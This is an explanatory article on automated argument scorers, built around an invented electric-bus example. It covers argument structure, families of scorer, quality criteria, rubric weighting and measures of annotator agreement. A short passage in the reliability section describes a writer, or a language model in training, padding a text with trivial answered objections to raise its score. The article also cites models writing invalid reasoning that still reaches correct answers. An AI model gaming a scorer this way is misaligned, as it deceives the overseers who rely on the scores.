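# Automated scoring of argument structure in machine-generated text: how it works, how reliable it is, and what it measures

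## What an argument scorer does

An argument scorer (hereafter "scorer") is software that scores how well a text argues, either overall or for parts of the argument. Schools and testing companies use scorers to grade essays. AI developers use them to compare language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and increasingly to train those models, with the score as the reward.

Besides the text, most scorers need the question it answers and a standard for judging it, which may be a rubric (a list of criteria, usually weighted), a set of essays already graded by teachers, or an instruction in plain English. A scorer that checks facts also needs documents to check them against. The output may be one mark for the whole text, a mark for each criterion, a verdict on each sentence, or a diagram of the argument from which another program calculates a mark.

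The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. It uses "argumentation" for the activity of exchanging reasons. An argument scorer assesses the structure. It works from the text and normally can't question the writer about it.

### The parts of an argument

The following short argument is an invented example, and later sections return to it:

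(1) The city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones.
(2) Electric buses cost less to run.
(3) A trial on one route cut fuel and maintenance spending by 30 per cent.
(4) Electric buses cost more to buy.
(5) A state grant covers the difference.

A claim is a statement that the writer wants the reader to accept. Statement 1 is the main claim in the bus text. A premise is a statement that the writer gives as a reason for or against a claim. These labels describe roles, so one statement can be both. Statement 2 is a premise for statement 1 and also a claim that statement 3 supports. Evidence is a premise that reports a fact, a source or data. Statement 3 is the clearest example because it reports a trial and a percentage.

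An argument graph is a diagram whose nodes are claims and premises and whose arrows mark support or attack. In the bus graph, support arrows run from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. An attack arrow runs from 4 to 1, because a higher purchase price is a reason against the change. Statement 5 is a reply to statement 4.

Statement 5 accepts statement 4 but removes its force as an objection. Electric buses still cost more to buy, but the city no longer pays the extra, so the price is no longer a reason against buying them. This makes statement 5 an undercut, an attack on the step from a premise to a conclusion. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with someone who reasons that it rained because the lawn is wet. The reply "the lawn isn't wet" denies the premise, whereas "the sprinkler ran overnight" accepts the premise and blocks the inference.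 The paper's software draws an undercut by placing an empty node in the middle of an arrow and aiming the attack at that node. Many simpler schemes can't represent this, and a person marking up the bus text under one of them would draw statement 5 as an ordinary attack on statement 4. Both graphs are defensible readings of the same five sentences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to grade a machine's graph against a single correct one.

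Undercuts can also target support. "The trial route was short and flat" leaves statement 3 true but weakens the step from 3 to 2, because that step relies on the unstated assumption that one route is a fair guide to the whole fleet. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the term still used for such an assumption, a warrant, which is the often unstated assumption that makes a premise count in favour of a claim. In *The Uses of Argument*, first published in 1958, he distinguished facts from warrants by the question each one answers. Facts answer "What have you got to go on?", and warrants answer "How do you get there?" In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British subject, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. More facts about Harry would not supply the warrant, since the challenger could ask how each new fact bears on the conclusion.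 Toulmin conceded that grammar does not always distinguish the two, and that the same sentence may state a fact in one context and serve as a warrant in another.

Unstated warrants are a practical problem for scorers. *GroundWork* (2026), which covers software for building arguments with a language model, notes that source documents often leave out warrants, assumptions and rebuttals. The software then has to supply them or do without. Pirozelli and colleagues have a language model write the missing assumptions and add them to the graph as implicit premises, though they warn that some of the additions are trivial. This may not preserve what Toulmin meant, since he took warrants to be licences for a step, different in kind from the data. *Toulmin’s Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted his scheme have often distorted the concept and lost what was worthwhile in it. Also, if the software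 fills the gap between 3 and 2 with a sensible assumption, the text may earn credit for reasoning that its writer never did.

Premises also differ in how they combine. An independent premise (often called "convergent" in the literature) supports a claim on its own. If the bus text added that electric buses are quieter, that would count in favour of statement 1 even if the fuel savings turned out to be imaginary. Linked premises support a claim only together. Statement 2 is linked to an unstated premise, something like "the city should cut its running costs", and neither gives any reason to buy electric buses without the other. Refuting one of a linked pair removes the support that both provided, while refuting an independent premise doesn't affect the others, so a scorer that treats every premise as independent will overrate some arguments that contain a refuted premise. The distinction is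 not easy for people to apply. Pirozelli and colleagues had two annotators rate their system's graphs from 1 to 3 on five criteria that called for judgement. The annotators gave the same rating 80 per cent of the time on whether the graphs sorted premises correctly into linked and independent, which was their lowest agreement on any of the five.

### Four families of scorer

Graph-extraction scorers turn a text into an argument graph and compute a score from the graph. They build the graph through argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the relations between them. In *ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, argument mining tasks range from splitting the text into units to naming the relations among them. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) lists political debates, legal documents, scientific articles and online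 discussions as the material that researchers have studied most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions working systems that help to identify fake news, others that recognise fallacies in political speech, and Project Debater, IBM's attempt to build a machine that could debate people.

The simplest way to turn an argument graph into a score is to count, for instance, the share of claims that have a premise or the number of objections that go unanswered. A more principled way comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 defined when an argument survives the attacks on it. In his framework, an argument *a* is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments *S* if, for every argument *b* that attacks *a*, some member of *S* attacks *b*. If each bus statement is an argument and 5 simply attacks 4, then 5 stands because nothing attacks it. It defeats 4, the only attacker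 of 1, so 1 stands too. The result would be the same if the state grant did not exist. Pirozelli and colleagues make the general point that such frameworks are good for working out what survives a dispute but poor for assessing how plausible a premise is or how strong a link is.

Claim-checking scorers split a text into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact, and compare each one with evidence. To check the bus text, a scorer would have to find the report of the trial and the terms of the grant. Statement 1 is a recommendation, which no document can confirm, so a claim checker either skips it or gives a meaningless result. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists fact verification among the applications that draw on argument mining, along with content moderation, legal analytics, peer review and writing support.

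Step scorers judge whether each step in a piece of reasoning follows from what came before. Developers mainly use them on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, especially in mathematics, where they use step scores to choose among several attempted solutions or to reward a model during training. A model trained to give these scores is called a process reward model. Mathematics suits the method because it has an agreed standard for a step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each step in a classical proof must preserve truth without exception. The move from "electric buses cost less to run" to "the city should buy them" does not meet that standard and is not intended to.

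Language-model judges are the easiest kind of scorer to set up. A judge is a language model prompted to rate a text or decide whether it meets a criterion, so creating a new scorer can take as little as one new sentence of instructions. Li and colleagues describe an example from ConQRet, a 2025 dataset on arguments that draw on retrieved documents. GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) decided whether the retrieved passages fully answered a complex question, and human experts handled only the borderline cases.

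The families overlap. A judge can rate single steps, and a claim checker may need a graph to identify which claims matter. The other three families now also rely heavily on language models. For example, the graph extractor of Pirozelli and colleagues is a chain of prompts to OpenAI's GPT models, with some rules to keep the graph well-formed.

### Where the field came from

Richard Whately, an English logician and later archbishop, suggested in his *Elements of Logic* of 1826 that students draw an argument as a tree. The idea did not spread far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians turned to mathematical proof towards the end of the century, and the study of everyday argument developed separately from logic. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley revived the diagram in 1950 with numbered statements and arrows, and Toulmin added the warrant in 1958. Automated essay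 grading has a separate history. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built a program that predicted teachers' grades from features a computer could count, such as essay length, without representing the argument. Argument mining began to grow quickly only in about 2013, when, according to Li and colleagues, there was too much text online to map by hand, since a detailed map of a fairly short text can take hundreds of hours. Early systems used a separate classifier for each task, each trained on its own small collection of labelled texts. Prompted language models now do much of this work. According to *GroundWork*, they find claims, premises and relations with less task-specific modelling and reconstruct content that a text only implies.

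### Reliability, measurement validity and the writer's aim

Suppose a scorer gives the bus text 4 out of 5. Before relying on that score, people need to know whether scoring the text again would give the same result, whether the score reflects the argument, and whether it would still do so if the writer had been trying to get a 5. People often treat a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

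Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same text agree. It can be low even when the scorer hasn't changed. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system's graphs varied considerably from one run to the next, and they suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent. Any score computed from such graphs could vary too.

Measurement validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. High reliability does not guarantee it. A program that counts words gives the same result every time, but it would raise the mark of the bus text if the writer repeated statement 2 in three different phrasings. Agreement between two scorers can also mislead. Li and colleagues warn of circular evaluation, in which a language model labels a system's training data and a model of the same family then grades that system. The system and the grader may agree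 because they share the same tendencies. Their agreement would then show up as excellent reliability but would be little evidence that either can tell a good argument from a bad one.

Logical validity is different from measurement validity, and the shared word causes a lot of confusion. An argument is logically valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The bus argument is not logically valid. A reader could accept statements 2 to 5 and still reject statement 1, perhaps because the city plans to replace its buses with trams. Adding the premise "the city should always buy whatever is cheapest to run" would make the argument close to valid, but few people would accept that premise. Logical validity is also not enough to make an argument good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that begging the question is formally impeccable, since any statement follows from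 itself. A scorer that tested only logical validity would give full marks to "The city should buy electric buses, therefore the city should buy electric buses", so it would have very poor measurement validity as a measure of how well a text argues.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight logical validity deserves in ordinary argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing support for the view that everyday reasoning mostly does not follow deductive rules and that new information can overturn its conclusions. The bus argument seems to fit this view. Learning that the depot cannot charge more than ten buses would weaken it without making any of its premises false, whereas a logically valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added. Other philosophers hold that deductive correctness should be the main test. Anyone who builds a scorer takes a side in this dispute,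 knowingly or not, when deciding which qualities should earn a higher score.

A score can also pass every test of reliability and measurement validity and then stop measuring argument quality once the writer writes to raise it. A scorer that gives credit for answered objections could work well on texts by people who have never heard of it, since writers who deal with objections tend to have thought about them. The exchange between statements 4 and 5 is a fair example. A writer who knows the rule can add that some residents may dislike the colour of the new buses, and that the city can paint them. This raises the count of answered objections without strengthening the case for electric buses. A student might find this trick after a few graded essays. A language model in training produces far more texts, and the training reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not the argument improved.

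## Choosing what to score

Whoever builds a scorer has to decide which qualities raise the score, and answering objections is only one option. Researchers have published lists of such qualities. The most useful are the parts of an argument in Toulmin's model, a 2017 taxonomy of argument quality, and a 2025 set of criteria for reasoning traces.

### The parts in Toulmin's model

The simplest approach is to check that an argument has the parts it needs. Toulmin's model has six, which *GroundWork* illustrates with a city debating protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add the lanes. The grounds, or evidence, are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. The warrant is that safer infrastructure lowers cyclists' risk of a crash. The backing for the warrant is road safety research and street design guidance. A qualifier narrows the claim or makes it less firm, for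 example by saying it applies especially to busy city roads. A rebuttal names a case where the claim might fail, such as a street where emergency vehicles need the traffic lane that the bike lane would replace.

Backing is easy to confuse with grounds. A count of injuries on streets with bike lanes is grounds, while a study of why barriers prevent crashes is backing, because it supports the general rule. A scorer that only looks for citations can't tell them apart.

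In the bus text, statement 1 is the claim, statement 3 supplies grounds and statement 4 is a rebuttal. The text has no stated warrant, backing or qualifier, so it has three of the six parts.

### A taxonomy of argument quality

Listing the parts of an argument does not show how good they are. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and derives 15 dimensions of quality from them. There are so many dimensions partly because people argue for different purposes, such as persuading an audience, resolving a dispute or recommending an action.

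One of the 15 is overall quality. The rest fall into three branches, each with a main dimension. The logical branch has cogency, which is how well the premises support the conclusion. The rhetorical branch has effectiveness, which is success in persuading the audience. The dialectical branch, which concerns the resolution of disagreements, has reasonableness. An argument is reasonable if it helps to settle the issue in a way its audience can accept. The narrower dimensions are:

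| Main dimension | Narrower dimension | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Each premise is worth believing |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together give enough reason to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The writer comes across as trustworthy |
| | Emotional appeal | The text stirs emotions that open the audience to the argument |
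| | Clarity | The language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
| | Appropriateness | The style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | The issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments as worth considering and the way the writer puts them |
| | Global relevance | The text helps people to reach a conclusion on the issue |
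| | Global sufficiency | The text adequately answers the objections that a writer could anticipate |

The logical branch uses acceptability instead of truth because people often can't establish whether a premise is true. It also separates relevance from sufficiency. In the bus text, a trial on one route is relevant to the running costs of electric buses but not sufficient for a conclusion about the whole fleet.

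Global sufficiency covers only objections that a writer could anticipate, because possible objections are unlimited. The bus text answers the objection about purchase price but does not address charging or range. Wachsmuth and colleagues use "rebut" to mean answering a counterargument, as statement 5 does, but in Toulmin's model a rebuttal is the challenge itself, such as statement 4. If a rubric's only wording is "contains a rebuttal", either statement could earn credit.

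Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate texts from online debates from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Of the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, 231 received the lowest majority score for global sufficiency and only one received the highest. That text opposed a ban on bottled water and answered the complaint about plastic by pointing to compostable bottles. A criterion that almost no text fully meets may be of little use for ranking ordinary texts, even if it describes good argument correctly.

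The dimensions are also less separate in practice than in the table. In the experts' ratings, cogency correlated with local sufficiency at 0.84, and overall quality correlated with reasonableness at 0.86. A rubric that adds up all these scores may count the same impression several times.

Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, looked at the same ratings and found that, for each of the three pairs of local and global dimensions, one expert had given both the same score more than 80 per cent of the time. They suspect that the experts, who were given no defined audience, imagined one. Acceptability depends on the audience. A transport official who has read the terms of the state grant may accept statement 5, while a resident who has never heard of the grant may not. Ivanova and Gubelmann would therefore remove acceptability from the logical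 branch and apply dialectical criteria only where the audience and context are known. Restricting the dialectical criteria seems right, and a designer can do it by naming the audience in the rubric. Removing acceptability from the logical branch solves less, because by their own account relevance and sufficiency also depend on the audience.

Small changes in wording can also alter a criterion. Under the expert definition of local acceptability, a premise is acceptable if a rater rationally thinks it is true, or sees no reason against believing that it may be true. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave students a simpler version, which requires reasons to be "individually believable: they could be true". Almost any premise could be true, so a student who took the wording literally would reject very few premises.

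### Criteria for reasoning traces

Reasoning traces often answer questions with a known right answer, which makes some other criteria possible. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sorted the many criteria in use into four:

- Groundedness: the step is true to the question and any documents supplied with it. The statement that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago fails if the document gives New York.
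- Validity: the step contains no error of inference or calculation. Some researchers require that it follow from earlier steps, others only that it not contradict them. This is looser than logical validity, so "step validity" is a clearer name.
- Coherence: the earlier steps supply what this step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing has explained where the 42 came from.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer. In a puzzle where the player must make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

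A step can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose a trace states that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step lacks step validity because the sum is wrong. When a model skips a step, the next one may be incoherent because the reader can't see where it came from, but it still has step validity if it follows from the question and the remaining steps.

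Utility is the easiest criterion to mistake for good reasoning. A model can guess the right answer directly from the question and still write invalid steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier call shortcut reasoning. They cite ProcessBench, a 2024 test set, where 51.8 per cent of the correct answers to one collection of olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning. Utility is also the hardest of the four criteria to apply to the bus text, because there is no agreed right answer to measure progress against.

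Coherence is hard to score for a different reason. People disagree about which steps a writer may leave out. One group of researchers marked the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, and another marked it as unnecessary. The names of the criteria also vary. In the published version of the survey, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) replaced "groundedness" with "factuality", although the earlier version had noted that common definitions of factuality leave out agreement with the question itself. A designer who borrows a criterion should copy its definition as well as its name.

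Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had a language-model judge mark traces from 1 to 5 on each part of a rubric adapted from the four criteria. They replaced step validity with "faithfulness", meaning internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. Scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. These three scores may all reflect one general impression of the logic. The final score is a plain average of the four marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a trace with the lowest mark for factuality and top marks for the other three criteria gets 0.75.

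### From criteria to one number

A rubric usually gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weights of those that the text meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, *c* is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the number of criteria. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a text that meets only the first two criteria scores (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths.

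Some rubrics also have penalty criteria with negative weights. In the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), penalties lower the numerator but don't change the denominator, and the final score can't go below 0 or above 1. If the text in the example also triggered a penalty of −2, its score would fall to 3/6, or 0.5. Rubrics can also give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need judgement, and *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a scale from 0 ("absent") to 4 ("fully present").

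The weights are usually based on someone's opinion, though they look precise. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common pitfalls.

Adding scores lets a text miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. In the example above, a text that failed the criterion with weight 3 would still get half marks by meeting the other two. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the text meets every criterion in the group. Addition also ignores dependencies between criteria, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out. The quality of the reply in statement 5 matters only if statement 4 is a real objection, but a sum can still reward the reply when it isn't.

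Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total when the judge returns graded scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 when a text meets one criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 for another. Even if the judge is right about both criteria, the first changes the total four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this as a source of distortion separate from any bias in the judge.

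How much these details matter is less clear. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of weighting and grouping, using the same criteria and verdicts throughout. None improved results consistently, and one weighting scheme raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points with one of the judges. The paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. That is reasonable for finished texts, but compensation may matter more when a model learns which criteria are easiest to meet.

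### Present or good

A text meets a presence criterion if it contains a given part, and a quality criterion if the part does its job. The bus text scores differently under the two:

| Part | Is it there? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Yes | Yes, it is clear what the city should do |
| Reason | Yes | Yes, lower running costs count in favour of the change |
| Evidence | Yes | No, one trial on one route is too little for a whole fleet |
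| Objection | Yes | Yes, the purchase price is an obvious concern |
| Reply | Yes | Yes, the grant removes the objection if it exists |

With equal weights, the text gets 5/5 for presence and 4/5 for quality. Even 4/5 is generous, because the text lost that point on its only evidence. A cogent argument needs premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, so a scorer that applied this definition strictly would fail the argument.

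A presence score can even rise as an argument gets worse. Suppose the writer adds: "What works on one route works on every route. The bus manufacturer says so. The city will almost certainly save money." These sentences add a warrant, backing and a qualifier, raising the text's score for Toulmin's parts from 3/6 to 6/6. But the warrant is implausible, the backing comes from a company that wants to sell buses, and the qualifier expresses more confidence than one trial can justify.

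The four professionals who tried the *GroundWork* software similarly distinguished a piece of evidence's role in an argument from its standing as evidence, which for them depended on authority, credibility, recency and context. The label "grounds" on a graph shows only the role.

### What the score is for

The right criteria depend on the decision the score will inform. A teacher deciding what to teach next can use a presence criterion to find out which students have yet to learn to raise objections. A city council deciding whether to buy a fleet needs a score that reflects local sufficiency and the truth of the premises. A campaign choosing between leaflets may care mostly about effectiveness. Effectiveness would be a poor guide for the council because, as Ivanova and Gubelmann note, even an invalid argument for an untenable conclusion can do well on rhetoric if it convinces people.

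Narrow criteria that a person or program can check one at a time make a score easier to explain and dispute. They also expose weaknesses that an overall score can hide. In the ratings by Wachsmuth and colleagues, a text in favour of banning plastic water bottles got the top majority score for overall quality but only the middle one for local sufficiency. However, a designer may choose criteria because they are easy to check and leave out the one that matters, for example by scoring whether a text cites a source but not whether the source is enough to support the claim.

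A holistic rating can take into account strengths and faults that nobody listed, and the way they combine. It can also be easier to agree on. The highest agreement between any two of the experts was slightly greater for overall quality than for any other dimension. But a writer can't tell from a single mark what to fix, and length or polish may raise the mark without anyone noticing.

A scorer can combine the two by giving a judge a list of specific criteria and asking for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues used such marks as the reward for training a small language model on medical questions, then tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9 per cent when the judge had no list and 35.9 per cent when the judge had criteria written for each question. Across their experiments, overall marks based on such lists worked better than weighted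 sums of separate verdicts. A fixed list of general criteria did poorly because it missed what particular questions required.

The evidence for specific criteria is stronger than the evidence for either way of combining them, though HealthBench is itself a rubric and so may favour models trained on one. The criteria also came from reference answers, and when Gunjal and colleagues generated them without those answers, the score dropped to 32.0 per cent. A designer writing criteria for the bus question has no reference answer and would have to decide what a good case for electric buses must contain.

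## Making human reference labels and measuring agreement

Once a designer has chosen the criteria, people use them to label real texts. Developers train or evaluate scorers with these labels, so flaws in the labels carry over into the scorer or its evaluation. Developers usually check the labels by testing whether people working separately assign the same ones.

### From guidelines to reference labels

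Researchers normally write labeling guidelines, train annotators to apply them, have at least two annotators label the same texts independently, and then settle the differences (adjudication). In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) roughly followed this procedure for 402 English essays from an online forum where students ask for feedback. Under their 31-page guidelines, annotators first read the whole essay to find its topic and the writer's position, because an earlier study found that this improves agreement. They then mark the main claims, the other claims and the premises, and finally link each premise to whatever it supports or attacks.

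Three non-native speakers of English labelled the essays. One had taken part in the earlier study, and the other two learned the task only from the guidelines. Stab and Gurevych wanted guidelines good enough to make joint training sessions unnecessary. Such sessions can raise agreement by teaching annotators unwritten habits that a new team couldn't reproduce. All three labelled 80 of the essays. The experienced annotator labelled the other 322 alone, so the agreement figures provide no direct evidence about the reliability of the labels in four fifths of the corpus.

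Stab and Gurevych held meetings to discuss disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, because the labels in an argument graph depend on one another. Which statements are premises depends on which statement is the claim, so a separate vote on each label can produce a graph that none of the annotators drew. In the meetings, they settled the claims and premises first, so that all three annotators could link the same statements, and then the links.

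Guidelines usually need revision after a first trial. In a pilot for the expert ratings behind the 2017 taxonomy, seven of the paper's authors rated 20 online comments and agreed poorly on every dimension. Wachsmuth and colleagues discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and cut the scale from four points to three, because the raters had seldom used the lowest and highest scores. Three of the seven then rated the full set of texts.

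### Boundaries, types and links

An annotator who marks up an argument decides where each unit begins and ends, what type of unit it is, and what it links to. Each decision needs its own measure of agreement, because annotators can agree on one and disagree on another.

Two annotators may label the sentence "The city should replace its diesel buses because electric ones cost less to run" differently. One marks the first seven words as a claim and the last six as a premise, while the other marks all 14 words as a claim. They agree that the sentence contains a claim but not on where it ends, and only the first annotator has a premise to link to the claim.

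Unit types are the easiest to compare if all annotators label the same list of units, but boundaries are harder because there is no such list. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) points out that open-ended extraction has no clear true negatives, meaning units that both annotators considered and rejected. The paper measures agreement on extracted statements with F1, which is twice the number of units two annotators share, divided by the sum of their two totals. If one marks 10 units, the other marks 14 and they share 8, F1 is 16/24, or 0.67.

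Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of contributions to French citizen consultations, the same annotations gave an F1 between annotators of 0.71 under one matching rule and 0.41 under a stricter one.

To measure agreement on links, researchers can list every ordered pair of statements and compare which pairs each annotator connected. The bus text has 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs but only four arrows. Stab and Gurevych compared 4,922 pairs of units from the same paragraphs, and most of those pairs also had no link. Two annotators can therefore agree on nearly every pair by leaving most of them blank.

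### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for the amount that luck would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

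Suppose annotators A and B decide whether each of 100 sentences contains a claim:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 sentences, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.80. Each answers yes 30 per cent of the time, so by chance they would both answer yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the sentences and both answer no on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

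Now suppose they look for something rarer, such as a reply to an objection:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, so kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

The reason is that two people who nearly always answer no will nearly always agree, even if they answer at random. Chance would produce about 42 disagreements in the first table and 13 in the second. The annotators had 20 and 10, so they avoided 22 of the 42 but only 3 of the 13. The low kappa reflects a real problem with the labels. Of the 12 sentences that at least one annotator marked as a reply, both marked only two, so the labels would be of little use to a developer who needs reliable examples of replies.

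A rare label can still have a high kappa. Stab and Gurevych's annotators marked only 0.9 per cent of pairs as attacks and agreed on 99.6 per cent of pairs, compared with about 98.2 per cent expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.74 for attacks and 0.71 for support, although support was about 20 times as common. Stab and Gurevych conclude that attacks are easier to identify than support, perhaps because words such as "admittedly" and "although" often signal an attack.

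Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. For the two tables, alpha is 0.53 and 0.24, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from 1 to 3, for example, a researcher can count a disagreement between 1 and 3 four times as heavily as one between 1 and 2.

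A version of alpha for text spans also measures agreement on boundaries. It treats the text as a continuous line of words or characters and compares where the annotators' units begin and end, so a boundary that is off by one word lowers the score much less than a missing unit. In the 14-word example above, a sentence-by-sentence measure for claims would show full agreement, whereas span alpha would count the disagreement over the last seven words. In the essays Stab and Gurevych studied, agreement on claims was 0.64 by sentence but 0.52 by span alpha. They attribute part of the gap to an annotator who often marked a whole sentence as a claim when it also contained a premise.

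Another measure, gamma, captures agreement on both boundaries and types in one number. *AAbAAC* (2026), a corpus of texts on autoimmunity, uses gamma to measure agreement on units and F1 to measure agreement on the links between them. A low gamma doesn't show whether annotators need clearer rules about boundaries or clearer definitions of the types.

### How well people agree

Argument annotation often produces only moderate agreement, as Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, observes. The figures vary with the texts and the task. Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues (2020), in *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German*, had three annotators label 50 student reviews of other students' business models. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) covers 226 Chinese student essays. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), 12 annotators labelled voting brochures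 in several of Switzerland's national languages. The table compares these corpora with the essays of Stab and Gurevych:

| Texts | Agreement on units | Agreement on links |
|---|---|---|
| English essays (Stab and Gurevych) | κ 0.88 for main claims, 0.83 for premises, 0.64 for other claims | κ 0.71 for support, 0.74 for attack |
| German student reviews (Wambsganss and colleagues) | α 0.57 | α 0.49 |
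| Chinese essays (*Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education*) | κ 0.95 for boundaries | κ 0.68 |
| Swiss voting brochures (*Swiss4Arg*) | α 0.58 for types, averaged over pairs of annotators | α 0.62 for the link and its target, averaged in the same way |

Stab and Gurevych treat agreement values above 0.7 as enough for tentative conclusions. By that standard, annotators agree well enough on the main claims and premises of student essays, and barely well enough on the support and attack links. Main claims are easy to find partly because they usually come in the introduction or the conclusion. Agreement on the German reviews falls short of the standard for both units and links.

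Annotators of the English essays most often confused claims with premises. *The GDN-CC Dataset* describes a similar problem with statements and premises, often where citizens gave their own beliefs or experience as a justification. "Every country has its own history and customs" is an opinion on its own but a premise if it supports a proposal. Since these labels describe a sentence's role in the argument, annotators can fully understand the sentence and still label it differently.

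Agreement can vary widely between labels in the same corpus of legal texts. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) compares two independent sets of labels for ten cases and reports span alpha for each label. Span alpha was 0.88 for background facts, 0.72 for conclusions and 0.57 for the court's analysis, but only 0.45 for procedural history, even though procedural history is mostly factual. An average would hide these differences, and Li and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement for every label.

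Agreement scores for scientific papers have a similar spread. Three annotators in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence contains a claim. Their alpha was about 0.65 for identifying the claim's subject and object, and 0.46 for its predicate. The 0.80 comes from 60 sentences and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.92. With samples this small, a difference of 0.1 between two corpora may be due to chance.

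Agreement can depend more on the annotators than on the texts. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, alpha ranged from 0.22 in one batch to 0.75 in another under the same guidelines. The paper attributes most of the variation to who did the labelling. In *Swiss4Arg*, agreement on types between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.23 to 0.86. French and German annotators agreed with one another about as well as annotators who shared a language, so language does not seem to be the main cause.

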